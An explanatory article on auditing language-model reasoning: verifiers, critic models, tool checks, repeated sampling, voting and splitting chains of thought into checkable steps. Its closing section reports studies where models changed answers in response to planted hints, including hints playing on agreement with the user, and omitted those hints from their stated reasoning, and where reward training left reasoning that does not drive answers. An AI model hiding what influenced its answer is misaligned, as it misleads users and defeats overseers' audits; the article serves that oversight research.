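# Auditing AI reasoning with critic models and tool checks

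## What it means to audit an AI model's reasoning

A large language model is a program that writes text a fragment at a time. On hard questions, current models usually write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Auditing this reasoning means checking it for errors by redoing the arithmetic, looking up the facts, and testing whether each conclusion follows from the lines above it. This kind of audit tests whether the written argument is sound, not whether it reflects the computation inside the model.

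Human experts can audit a model's reasoning, but slowly. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade 200 model-written solutions to olympiad-level problems, containing 1,860 steps. The grading took over 500 hours, or roughly 15 minutes per step. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models that wrote the solutions, took at most 15 minutes to write a whole solution. Because experts check solutions much more slowly than models write them, programs and other language models have to do most of the auditing, so it matters how far people can trust them.

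### Why two attempts at one question differ

The model uses all the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The surrounding software draws, or samples, one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. If "therefore" has a probability of 0.6 and "however" 0.3, about three attempts in ten will continue with "however", and everything after that will build on a different sentence. A setting called temperature controls how readily the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely one, so repeated attempts should match.

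Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different responses to the same request. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports sending one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The texts differed because computers round the results of additions. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different total, and the order depends on how many requests the server is processing together. Once the researchers made the order independent of the server's load, all 1,000 texts were identical.

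Both birthplaces are correct, so the difference doesn't matter in that example, but in reasoning tasks such variation affects scores. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each combination of model, reasoning strategy and task 30 times. On a set of questions that require linking several facts, the leading strategy outscored its nearest rival in only 77% of paired runs, so someone comparing the two on a single run each could easily pick the weaker one. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation.

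In statistical terms, bias is the part of a model's error that repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measure both in *The Hot Mess of AI* by putting the same question to one fixed model, usually at least 30 times. (Older statistical usage would retrain the model each time.) Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question 100 times, and the right answer is A. If it picks A 40 times and spreads the other 60 attempts evenly over B, C and D, it has a variance problem, and taking its most common answer would give the right answer. If it picks C every time, it has a bias problem. Repeating the question doesn't help in that case, and catching the error takes a check that does not share the bias.

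### The parts of an audit

The generator is the model whose reasoning is being audited. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function from a problem to a probability distribution over responses, from which the model samples its response. A verifier takes the problem and one response and returns 1 to accept the response or 0 to reject it. A verifier can also judge a single step, and it can be a language model, an ordinary program or a proof checker.

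A critic is a language model, possibly a second copy of the generator, that reads the generator's reasoning and describes errors in it. Its description is only a claim until something confirms it, so *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a claim plus a witness, which is evidence that a verifier can evaluate, such as a counterexample or a failing test. A critic that writes only "Step 4 looks doubtful" has given no witness. It could instead write, "Step 4 claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, but n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41." A verifier can check that counterexample with a calculator.

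Using the calculator here is a tool check, meaning a check whose result comes from outside the model. Other tool checks include running code, searching documents, and using a proof assistant (software that accepts a proof only when every step obeys formal rules). An audit is the whole procedure, whether it uses critics, tools, or both.

### Four kinds of error

| Kind of error | Example of a faulty step | What is wrong |
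|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | "17 × 24 = 398" | The product is 408 |
| False fact | "Sydney is the capital of Australia" | The capital is Canberra |
| Invalid inference | "Every square is a rectangle and this shape is a rectangle, so it is a square" | Many rectangles are not squares |
| Missing premise or condition | "ax = bx, so a = b" | This fails if x is zero, and no earlier step rules that out |

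Missing conditions are hard to catch because the text may contain no false sentence. Pandit and colleagues collected a solution in which Claude Sonnet 4 argued by cases on a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist and left out a case. The human graders rejected the step, but a ByteDance model acting as verifier accepted it.

Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, took 583 school and early-university problems that Meta's Llama-3.3-70B had got wrong and sorted the errors by hand into 21 classes. They counted 61 wrong numerical calculations, 19 misremembered theorems or formulas, 57 implications that did not follow, and 53 cases where the model ignored a condition stated in the problem. In the largest class, with 77 cases, the model applied a theorem without meeting its prerequisites or mishandled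 its conclusion. Someone who audited only the arithmetic would therefore miss most of these errors. The proportions may differ for stronger models, and the sample excludes problems where the model reached a right answer through wrong steps.

A few failures fit none of the four kinds. In 37 of the cases that Yoshida and colleagues sorted, the model derived the right result and then gave a different one as its answer. The list of errors in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) includes solutions that prove or compute something other than what was asked, and every step of such a solution can pass inspection.

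Auditors also have to decide how to count errors that follow from earlier ones. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) uses a separate label, accumulation error, for a step that goes wrong because it builds on an earlier mistake. Pandit and colleagues' graders simply marked such steps incorrect. If step 2 of 6 contains a mistake and every later step goes wrong because of it, an audit that flags only step 2 has found the one original error under the first method, but only one of five incorrect steps under the second.

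### Recall, false alarms and precision

That choice directly affects the numbers people use to judge an audit. Recall is the share of real errors that the audit flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct steps that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that point to real errors.

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 steps, of which 100 are wrong, and the audit flags 80 of the wrong steps and 90 of the 900 correct ones. Recall is 80%, the false-alarm rate is 10%, and precision is 80 out of 170, or 47%. If the same audit, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, checks a better generator that makes only 20 errors in 1,000 steps, it flags 16 of the errors and 98 correct steps, so precision falls to 14%. Precision depends on how often the generator errs, so a precision figure from one model does not carry over to another.

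Accuracy can mislead too. Human graders marked 1,080 of the 1,860 steps in *Hard2Verify* as correct, so a verifier that approved every step would agree with them 58% of the time but catch no errors. The weaker models that Pandit and colleagues tested came close to approving everything. Published rates can also be misread, because Pandit and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both treat a *correct* step or answer as the "positive" case. Their true negative rate is therefore the recall of errors, and one minus their true positive rate is the false-alarm rate.

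### Is checking easier than producing?

Auditing a model's reasoning rests on the premise that checking a step takes less skill than writing it. Otherwise, an auditor might as well solve the problem again. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives sudoku as an example: filling the grid means trying many candidates against the constraints, while checking a finished grid is trivial. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to chains of thought. A solver has to find a consistent sequence of deductions that connects the premises to the conclusion, while a checker only has to test whether the written steps are valid.

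Similarly, "Is Paris the capital of France?" is an easier question than "What is the capital of France?". Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts and found that the models could confirm a fact before they could produce it. When further training replaced an old answer with a new one, the models produced the new answer but still accepted both as correct, which made them poor judges of which answer was current.

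Wei's essay also lists tasks where checking an answer is no easier than producing it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet of bison and broccoli takes seconds to propose but would take years to test. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives one reason checking can be harder: when many answers are correct, a generator needs to produce only one of them, while a verifier must judge borderline cases.

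Preparation can make checking easier. Wei points out that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and that good test cases spare a reviewer from reading code line by line. But someone has to supply the key or the tests, and *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) notes that the research comparing generation with verification has all measured checking against a given standard. A critic similarly helps by narrowing the search. Once it has named n = 40, confirming the error takes a moment. Establishing that no error remains is much harder because it means checking every step, including any that are missing.

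Measurements on language models show this unevenness. Zhou and colleagues tested 14 open models and GPT-4o as both generators and verifiers, on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Verifiers recognised correct answers more reliably on easy problems than on hard ones. Errors by strong generators were harder to catch than errors by weak ones, which makes the best models harder to audit. Verifiers that were better at solving problems were also better at verifying, but the relationship was linear only at medium difficulty.

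*Hard2Verify* seems more encouraging. Its three generators, all leading models in 2025, graded their own solutions, and on nearly every problem they graded a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that verifying tends to be easier than solving. But a model that approved all its own steps would score exactly its share of correct steps, so a higher score means only that the model flagged more wrong steps than correct ones.

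### Accepting an answer or training on it

One use of an audit is to decide whether to accept an answer, or which of several candidate answers to keep. Even an imperfect verifier can help with this. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulated keeping the best-scoring of 4,096 candidates, and found that a verifier whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality gave about half the improvement of a perfect one.

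The verifier's other use is in training, where the generator is rewarded for reasoning that the verifier approves. Wei argues that the ease of training a model on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. But training also leads the generator to find and repeat errors that the verifier wrongly approves, so a wrong approval does more harm than the one bad answer it would give a user. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* therefore calls for an accurate, efficient verifier that stays robust when a generator trains against it, and argues that only formal settings such as proof checking, program execution and the rules of games offer one today.

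An audit follows much the same order for either purpose. The auditor asks the model the question several times and measures how much the answers vary, then splits a chain of thought into steps small enough to check. The auditor uses programs and proof checkers to check calculations, code and proofs, and searches sources to check factual claims. Critic models review what the tools cannot settle, and other models may respond to the criticism. The auditor then combines the verdicts, which depends on having chosen reviewers that do not all miss the same things, and tests the whole process on known errors. It makes sense to train a model on the verdicts, or to rely on them in real mathematics, software and research, only after such a test.

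## Measuring how much a model's answers vary

Before auditing a model, an auditor can measure how much of its error is bias and how much is variance by asking it questions with known answers, many times each, and recording its answers. The record needs to include the answers themselves, not just whether each was right. If a model answers a question correctly four times out of nine, the correct answer wins a vote when the five wrong answers all differ but loses when they are all the same. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) shows that right-or-wrong labels alone generally do not determine how accurate a vote over the answers would be.

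### Splitting the error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues start from a standard identity in statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 when the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 when every mistake departs from what the model usually does.

For example, a model might answer a question with two options, picking the right one, A, with probability p and the wrong one, B, with probability 1 − p. We can write A as (1, 0) and B as (0, 1), and measure error as squared distance from A. The error is then 0 for A and 1² + 1² = 2 for B, so the average error is 2(1 − p). The model's average answer is (p, 1 − p), and its squared distance from A, 2(1 − p)², is the bias². The rest of the average error, 2p(1 − p), is the variance. Incoherence is the variance divided by the average error, so in this case it equals p, the chance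 of being right.

| Chance of a right answer per sample | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence | Chance that a majority of 11 is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.95 | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 75% |
| 30% | 1.40 | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 8% |

When a model answers such a question correctly 95% of the time, its few errors are mostly random, and a majority vote over its repeated answers removes nearly all of them. When it is right only 30% of the time, it usually gives the wrong answer, so voting makes it wrong even more often.

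A model with a high score can still make the same errors every time. Suppose two models both score 95% on a set of 100 two-option questions. One has a 95% chance of being right on each question, while the other is always right on 95 questions and always wrong on the other five. Dividing total variance by total error gives an incoherence of 0.95 for the first model and 0 for the second. Taking the majority answer from 11 samples would fix almost all of the first model's errors but none of the second's. Because their accuracy scores are the same, only repeated sampling can show this difference.

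### What the measurements show

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They used GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (repairing real software) and questions about AI safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its training objectives. They collected 30 answers to each GPQA and MMLU question, three with each of ten different sets of example questions in the prompt. For SWE-bench they recorded which of the software's tests each attempt passed.

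In every model and task the researchers measured, errors became more incoherent as the reasoning got longer. Harder questions tend to lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty alone might have explained this. To control for difficulty, the researchers compared attempts at the same question. For each GPQA question, they split the attempts at the median reasoning length. The longer half was substantially more incoherent than the shorter half but about as accurate. On each SWE-bench task, attempts with more actions showed the same pattern.

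*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts the correlation but offers another explanation. On many questions, a short argument may support only one or two of the options, while a long one can make a plausible case for more of them. The pattern would then come from the questions, not the models. This is a fair objection to any claim about what causes the incoherence, but it matters less to an auditor, who can still treat unusually long reasoning as a hint that another attempt may end differently.

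The effect of model size is less clear. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors on easy MMLU questions became less incoherent, while their errors on the hardest questions stayed about as incoherent or became more so, though the researchers call this last trend noisy. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the raw data in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* and attribute the pattern to the measure. The main results use a logarithmic version of the formula, which counts almost all of the error as variance whenever the most common answer is right. A model that answers correctly eight times out of nine gets an incoherence of 1.000, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine gets 0.125. Weak models more often give the same wrong answer every time, which lowers their incoherence scores. Incoherence can therefore rise with accuracy even when the model changes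 its answer less often.

Graham and colleagues tried four other measures on the hardest fifth of MMLU, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. All four fell from the smallest to the largest model in each of three open families. The squared-error version has a similar problem, since in the two-option example a better model is always more "incoherent". High incoherence describes the errors that remain and does not mean that a model is erratic. *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* drew similar complaints about the word, and members of Hägele's team agreed that it had caused confusion. One suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and the team revised its blog post. An auditor should compute both how often the answers change and what share of the errors comes from those changes.

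Newer models can answer some kinds of question very consistently. Graham and colleagues put 175 questions about values, high-stakes advice and the models themselves to 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Each model answered each question 20 times. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible with one another on 71% to 94% of the questions. But the researchers chose questions on which a coherent model would have little reason to contradict itself, so these figures are weak evidence of how consistent models are on hard mathematics.

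A model can also be consistently wrong. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's temperature-zero answer and 15 further samples all give essentially the same wrong answer. On short science and trivia questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but their self-consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors. This is closer to the trend Hägele and colleagues found on easy questions than to the one they found on hard questions.

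In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared the same models with their reasoning mode on and off, across 74,944 samples. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. This does not necessarily conflict with Hägele and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning scatters errors, because they mostly compared long and short attempts made under the same settings. When they gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

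### When a majority vote helps

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, means sampling several chains of thought and keeping the most common final answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, an older Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on grade-school mathematics problems.

Adding samples doesn't always make a vote more accurate, although the same guide says it does. As *Odds Law* (2026) explains, voting over independent samples follows Condorcet's jury theorem. With two options, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as votes are added if each sample is right more than half the time, and approaches zero if each is right less than half the time. If each sample has a 60% chance of being right, going from 11 votes to 101 raises the chance of a correct majority from 75% to about 98%. If each has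 a 30% chance, the same increase lowers it from 8% to practically zero. With more than two options, the correct answer can still win when the model gives it only 30% of the time, if the wrong votes are spread over several answers.

Hard questions often fall on the wrong side of this line. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that on most of the hard science problems in its tests, small models did worse with a vote over 64 samples than with a single sample. Neither the level of agreement nor the model's uncertainty about its next tokens identified the problems where voting would help. Althoubi tested weighting the votes by confidence in 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, and none beat a plain majority vote once the analysis allowed for the number of comparisons.

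When problems are easy for a model, voting over several answers has few errors to correct. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) notes that when a model solves 98% of a set of competition problems at the first attempt, one sample is enough for most of them. It also describes an earlier method that stops sampling once the answers converge. That method used up to 7.9 times fewer samples and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy.

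Voting over many samples helps very little when they all share an error. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this on Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models and measured each error in powers of ten. For the median model, the average error on each question, which every attempt at that question shares, accounted for about 91% of the variance in error across the whole set, so 30 answers carried about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. This happened even though numerical estimates are well suited to averaging, since those that are too high can offset those that are too low.

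Combining 30 answers reduced the median model's error by only 1.7%. If the answers to each question had been centred on the truth, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Raising the temperature changed the combined error by about 1% at most, and three rounds of debate made the answers more similar but did not change the error they shared. The models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters and ran with their reasoning modes off, so a leading model could do better. But the answers of large commercial models can vary even less. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), Claude predicted how individual people would vote, and it gave the same prediction in all five runs for over 99% of them. Using five runs instead of one made no statistically detectable difference to its errors for the worst-served group of voters.

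By contrast, when Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to GPQA questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, and bias stayed the same. An average of 32 answers therefore has about one thirty-second of the variance of a single answer. Averaging helps more when variance makes up a larger share of the original error.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

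In normal use there is no answer key, so nobody can calculate bias, but an auditor can still check whether the samples agree. An 11–0 vote is usually safer than a 6–5 vote if the model's wrong answers scatter. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) gives the exact condition. If the model's wrong answers always split evenly between at least two alternatives, no wrong answer can have more than half of the probability, so any answer with more than half must be right. But if the wrong answers are all the same, even near-unanimous agreement doesn't show that the answer is right. An auditor can't tell which situation applies without knowing the right answer.

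One detector that Tan and colleagues tested groups sampled answers by meaning and treats a wide spread as a sign of error. Its score is the chance that it rates a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, the detector scored 0.88 on scattered errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones.

Paraphrasing the question during sampling is worthwhile because it can expose some errors that repeated sampling with the same wording misses. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Cracks*, observe that models sometimes solve a paraphrased problem after failing the original, and that reasoning that leads to a right answer tends to hold up under paraphrasing. A model that repeats the same wrong answer under one wording may therefore give different answers under several.

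A second model can catch errors that the first model makes consistently. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use this difference to test answers. They give the second model the question and the first model's answer, then calculate how improbable each token of the answer is under the second model. In their example, Llama-3-8B gives 1942 with high confidence as the year the United States entered the Second World War. Qwen2.5-7B assigns that token a low probability, which flags the answer for checking. The test takes little compute because the second model doesn't have to write anything, and it needs neither an answer key nor training.

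On MMLU this test scored 0.73 on the same scale, averaged over pairs of models, against 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The largest gains came where the first model's uncertainty was useless. For answers by OLMo-7B, that uncertainty scored 0.50, while Qwen2.5-7B's surprise scored 0.90. The first model was sometimes the better guide, as on trivia questions with a supporting passage, where Llama-3-8B's surprise at its own answers scored 0.89 and Qwen2.5-7B's surprise at them scored 0.77. Gorbett and Jana used models of at most 8 billion parameters. They acknowledge that having the second model produce its own answer and comparing the two detects errors better, but takes ten to a hundred times as much computation, or more.

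Agreement between models doesn't prove that an answer is correct, because different models can make the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Resampling helps with errors that vary from run to run, and a second model helps only with errors it doesn't share, so the safest check on a repeated error is a calculation or source that doesn't depend on any model's output.

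Such a check will sometimes overrule the majority answer, and it can be wrong to do so. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) therefore counts rescues, where the override corrects a wrong answer, separately from regressions, where it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. A check with 20 rescues and 15 regressions on 1,000 questions raises accuracy by half a percentage point, but that net gain doesn't show how many regressions there were.

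## Turning a chain of thought into steps that can be checked

A vote compares only final answers, so an auditor who wants to find out where an answer went wrong has to check the reasoning itself. To prepare for this, the auditor splits the text into steps, notes which earlier steps each one relies on, and sets aside passages where the model is only trying out an idea.

### An example: electricity use in 2030

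Suppose someone asks a model, "How much electricity will data centres use in 2030 if 2025's growth continues?" The model writes the five steps below, which are invented for illustration. Amounts are in terawatt-hours (TWh), or billions of kilowatt-hours.

| Step | Text | Relies on | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Data centres used 415 TWh in 2024." | A source | None |
| 2 | "They used 458 TWh in 2025." | A source | The figure in the source is 485 |
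| 3 | "That is growth of 10.4%." | Steps 1 and 2 | None of its own |
| 4 | "Five more years of this growth gives 458 × 1.104⁵ = 851 TWh." | Steps 2 and 3 | The product is 751 |
| 5 | "Data-centre electricity use in 2030 will be 851 TWh." | Step 4 | The condition "if 2025's growth continues" is missing |

The true figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA). *Energy demand from AI* gives about 415 TWh for 2024, and *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives 485 TWh for 2025. Growth in 2025 was therefore 16.9%, and five more years at that rate would bring the total to about 1,060 TWh. The missing condition matters because the IEA expects slower growth. It projects 950 TWh for 2030, which works out at about 14% a year.

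### Where one step ends and the next begins

These five steps are short and already numbered, but a real chain of thought can run to hundreds of steps of continuous text. Wang, Singh and colleagues note in *Reasoning Jury* (2026) that most researchers start a new step at every blank line. This can split a piece of code or a long derivation, and it works badly if the model rarely leaves blank lines. A strong language model can mark the steps instead, but it may put the boundaries in different places each time, and it sometimes alters the wording, so the auditor is no longer checking the original text. Wang and colleagues chose to start a new step at a blank line only if the text before it ends with a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark.

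Even then, one step can contain several claims. If the model had put steps 1 to 3 into one paragraph, two facts and a calculation would count as a single step under the rule. A "wrong" verdict on that step wouldn't show which of the three to fix, and the facts need a different check from the calculation.

An auditor who controls the prompt can avoid much of this by asking the generator to number its steps. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) went further in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*. Their software prompted the model for a single observation, calculation or deduction, and added it to the text before prompting for the next. They tested eight open models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and commonsense questions.

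When an answer key showed that the final answer was wrong, the model had to name its first wrong step. The software deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from there. The remaining steps were free of errors in 60–80% of cases. When the models instead wrote ordinary continuous reasoning and had to quote the faulty passage, the remaining text was free of errors in only 30–45% of cases. A new attempt was two to four times as likely to succeed if it had an error-free beginning.

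These percentages are less certain than they look because Samanta and colleagues had no human labels for the first error. They relied on three other models, which all named the same step only 51% of the time, and used the earliest step named when the three disagreed. A model could also score well by always naming a very early step, since no errors would remain before it. But the larger models' choices clustered around the reference step, so naming early steps explains little of their success.

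Numbering the steps also doesn't show a model whether its answer is wrong. When Samanta and colleagues had each model judge its own answer without an answer key, the procedure made 10.9% of the right answers wrong and corrected only 6.2% of the wrong ones. They got a net gain only after adding a rule that restored the original answer whenever the model finished without approving a new one.

### Claims and exploration

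Models often try an approach, find that it fails, and move on. Flagging every abandoned idea would raise many false alarms, so an audit needs a rule for what counts as a claim. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, looked for the first step that commits to a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the model's own earlier reasoning. Under their rule, a model can apply conservation of energy correctly and then drop the approach without making an error, but applying the principle incorrectly is an error even if the model later drops the approach. A plausible claim with an incomplete justification is not an error, but a later step that goes wrong because of the gap is.

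Experts often disagree about where the first error is. In a pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators marked 18 solutions to physics problems. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on exactly which step came first. Allowing a difference of one step raised that to 64%. In their discussions, the annotators disagreed most about how to treat exploration, and the researchers used the pilot to settle on a rule for it. In the main study, when physicists and a separate review by language models both named a step, they still picked the same one only 51% of the time. An audit that names the step next to the official one may therefore be as good as a human expert's, and scoring only exact matches will understate its usefulness.

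### Recording what each step relies on

The third column of the table above shows which steps would need rechecking if an earlier one changed. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) base a method of checking proofs on such a record. A language model rewrites the proof as a set of blocks in ordinary mathematical English. Each block states its premises, its conclusion, and the argument from one to the other. A graph records which other blocks' conclusions each block uses, and it must not contain a loop, because that would make the argument circular. A second structure records shared assumptions, such as "let S be a vector space", so later blocks don't have to repeat them.

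Step 4 of the electricity example would become a block with three premises: use in 2025 was 458 TWh, it grew by 10.4% that year, and it will keep growing by the same percentage every year until 2030. The third premise is not in the original steps. Writing it down shows that the model treated "growth continues" as growth by the same percentage each year, not by the same number of terawatt-hours. It also makes the error in step 5 easier to see, since step 5 states the conclusion of this block without that premise.

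A language model then checks the blocks one at a time. It assumes that earlier blocks are correct, but wherever the proof uses an earlier block's conclusion, it checks that the block's premises hold. This targets the most common type of error in Yoshida and colleagues' count, where a model applied a theorem without meeting its prerequisites. Another call to the model decides which reported faults are serious enough to count, so a typo doesn't necessarily lead to a rejection.

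In one solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, an early block contained a proof that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. In a later block, this result was treated as if it meant that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The check caught the error because it compared the two statements without the rest of the proof.

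Barkallah and colleagues compared this method with giving the same model the original proof and asking it to find the errors:

| Test | Checking rewritten blocks | Checking the original proof |
|---|---|---|
| *Hard2Verify*, eight runs | About 90% of wrong steps found, with 28% fewer false flags per proof | About 90% of wrong steps found |
| 100 research papers with 109 errors that their authors later corrected, eight runs | More errors found, but roughly 40% still missed | Fewer errors found, with more false alarms |
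| 16 model-written proofs of research problems, with 24 errors found by expert referees, one run | 66% of errors found, with 77% precision | 54% of errors found, with 76% precision |

The last comparison is the most demanding, because the method had to explain each error as well as locate it. But it included only 24 errors, so a gap of 12 percentage points amounts to about three errors. The method's advantage across all three tests is stronger evidence than the size of that gap. On *Hard2Verify*, the model also did better with the rewritten proof in one piece than with the original, so some of the benefit seems to come from the rewriting alone.

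If the rewritten proof differs from the original, the audit may miss a real error or report one that the original doesn't contain. Barkallah and colleagues reduce this risk by having a model compare the two versions and patch any differences. Their method doesn't guarantee correctness the way a proof in a formal language does, because a language model still judges every block. They have tested it only on mathematics.

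Some flaws lie between steps, such as a missing necessary step. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, look for these by turning five attempts at the same problem into graphs and merging them. Merging removes links with little support across the attempts and can fill in a step missing from one attempt with a step from another. Like voting, this works only when the model's omissions vary between attempts.

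### Errors that carry over into later steps

An audit that checks each step on the assumption that the earlier ones are right will pass step 3, because 458 is 10.4% more than 415, even though the real growth rate was 16.9%. It then reports three errors, in steps 2, 4 and 5. Under the stricter rule that Pandit and colleagues' graders used, step 3 is also wrong, which makes four. Yeadon and colleagues record only the first false step, here step 2, so that their annotators don't have to judge which error did the most damage.

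The lenient rule is the most useful for repairing an argument, since every flag marks something to fix. The strict rule is safer if a reader might reuse a single step, such as the growth rate, elsewhere. Under any of these rules, the auditor has to rework everything that relies on a corrected step. Correcting only the multiplication in step 4 changes the answer from 851 to 751 TWh, which is further from the right answer of about 1,060.

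### When the written reasoning did not produce the answer

Even a perfect audit of the text may not show how the model reached its answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reports what influenced the answer. A common test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model then switches its answer to C, the hint probably influenced it, and researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

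In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open models with 498 questions in science and general knowledge. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9%, the highest. When the hint played on a model's tendency to agree with the user, models acknowledged it in only 53.9% of cases. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues found acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

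Small differences between such figures mean little, because each figure depends on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. But the gap between the best and worst models is much larger, and even the best model left out the hint about one time in ten.

The auditor's choice of text also matters, because many models write a long stretch of reasoning and then a shorter explanation for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that a keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the explanations. A keyword search is a crude test, but the gap is wide enough that an auditor should use the full reasoning whenever the developer provides it.

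Training can leave a model with reasoning that has little to do with its answers. Developers often train models by rewarding correct final answers, whatever the steps look like. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, used two measures to see what this does to the reasoning. The first, causal importance, cuts the reasoning off after each token and makes the model answer immediately:

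causal importance = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T), summed over k = 1 to T

Here T is the number of tokens in the reasoning, and pₖ is the probability that the model gives its eventual answer after seeing only the first k tokens. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are the same. If the model is as likely to answer "851 TWh" after the first word of step 1 as after step 5, causal importance is about zero, meaning the steps made no difference to the answer.

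The second measure, sufficiency, tests whether someone else could get an answer from the reasoning. The researchers delete the final answer wherever it appears and give the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without. The reasoning passes if the second model gives the same answer both times. This is a lenient test, since reasoning can pass with steps missing.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 40 kinds of puzzle and problem. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well, so it probably never needed the reasoning. On a matrix manipulation task, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate results, which left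 an auditor almost nothing to check. Training on a few good worked examples beforehand raised both measures, as did rewarding the measures directly. The models in these experiments had at most 7 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for problems that a model cannot solve without writing out the work.

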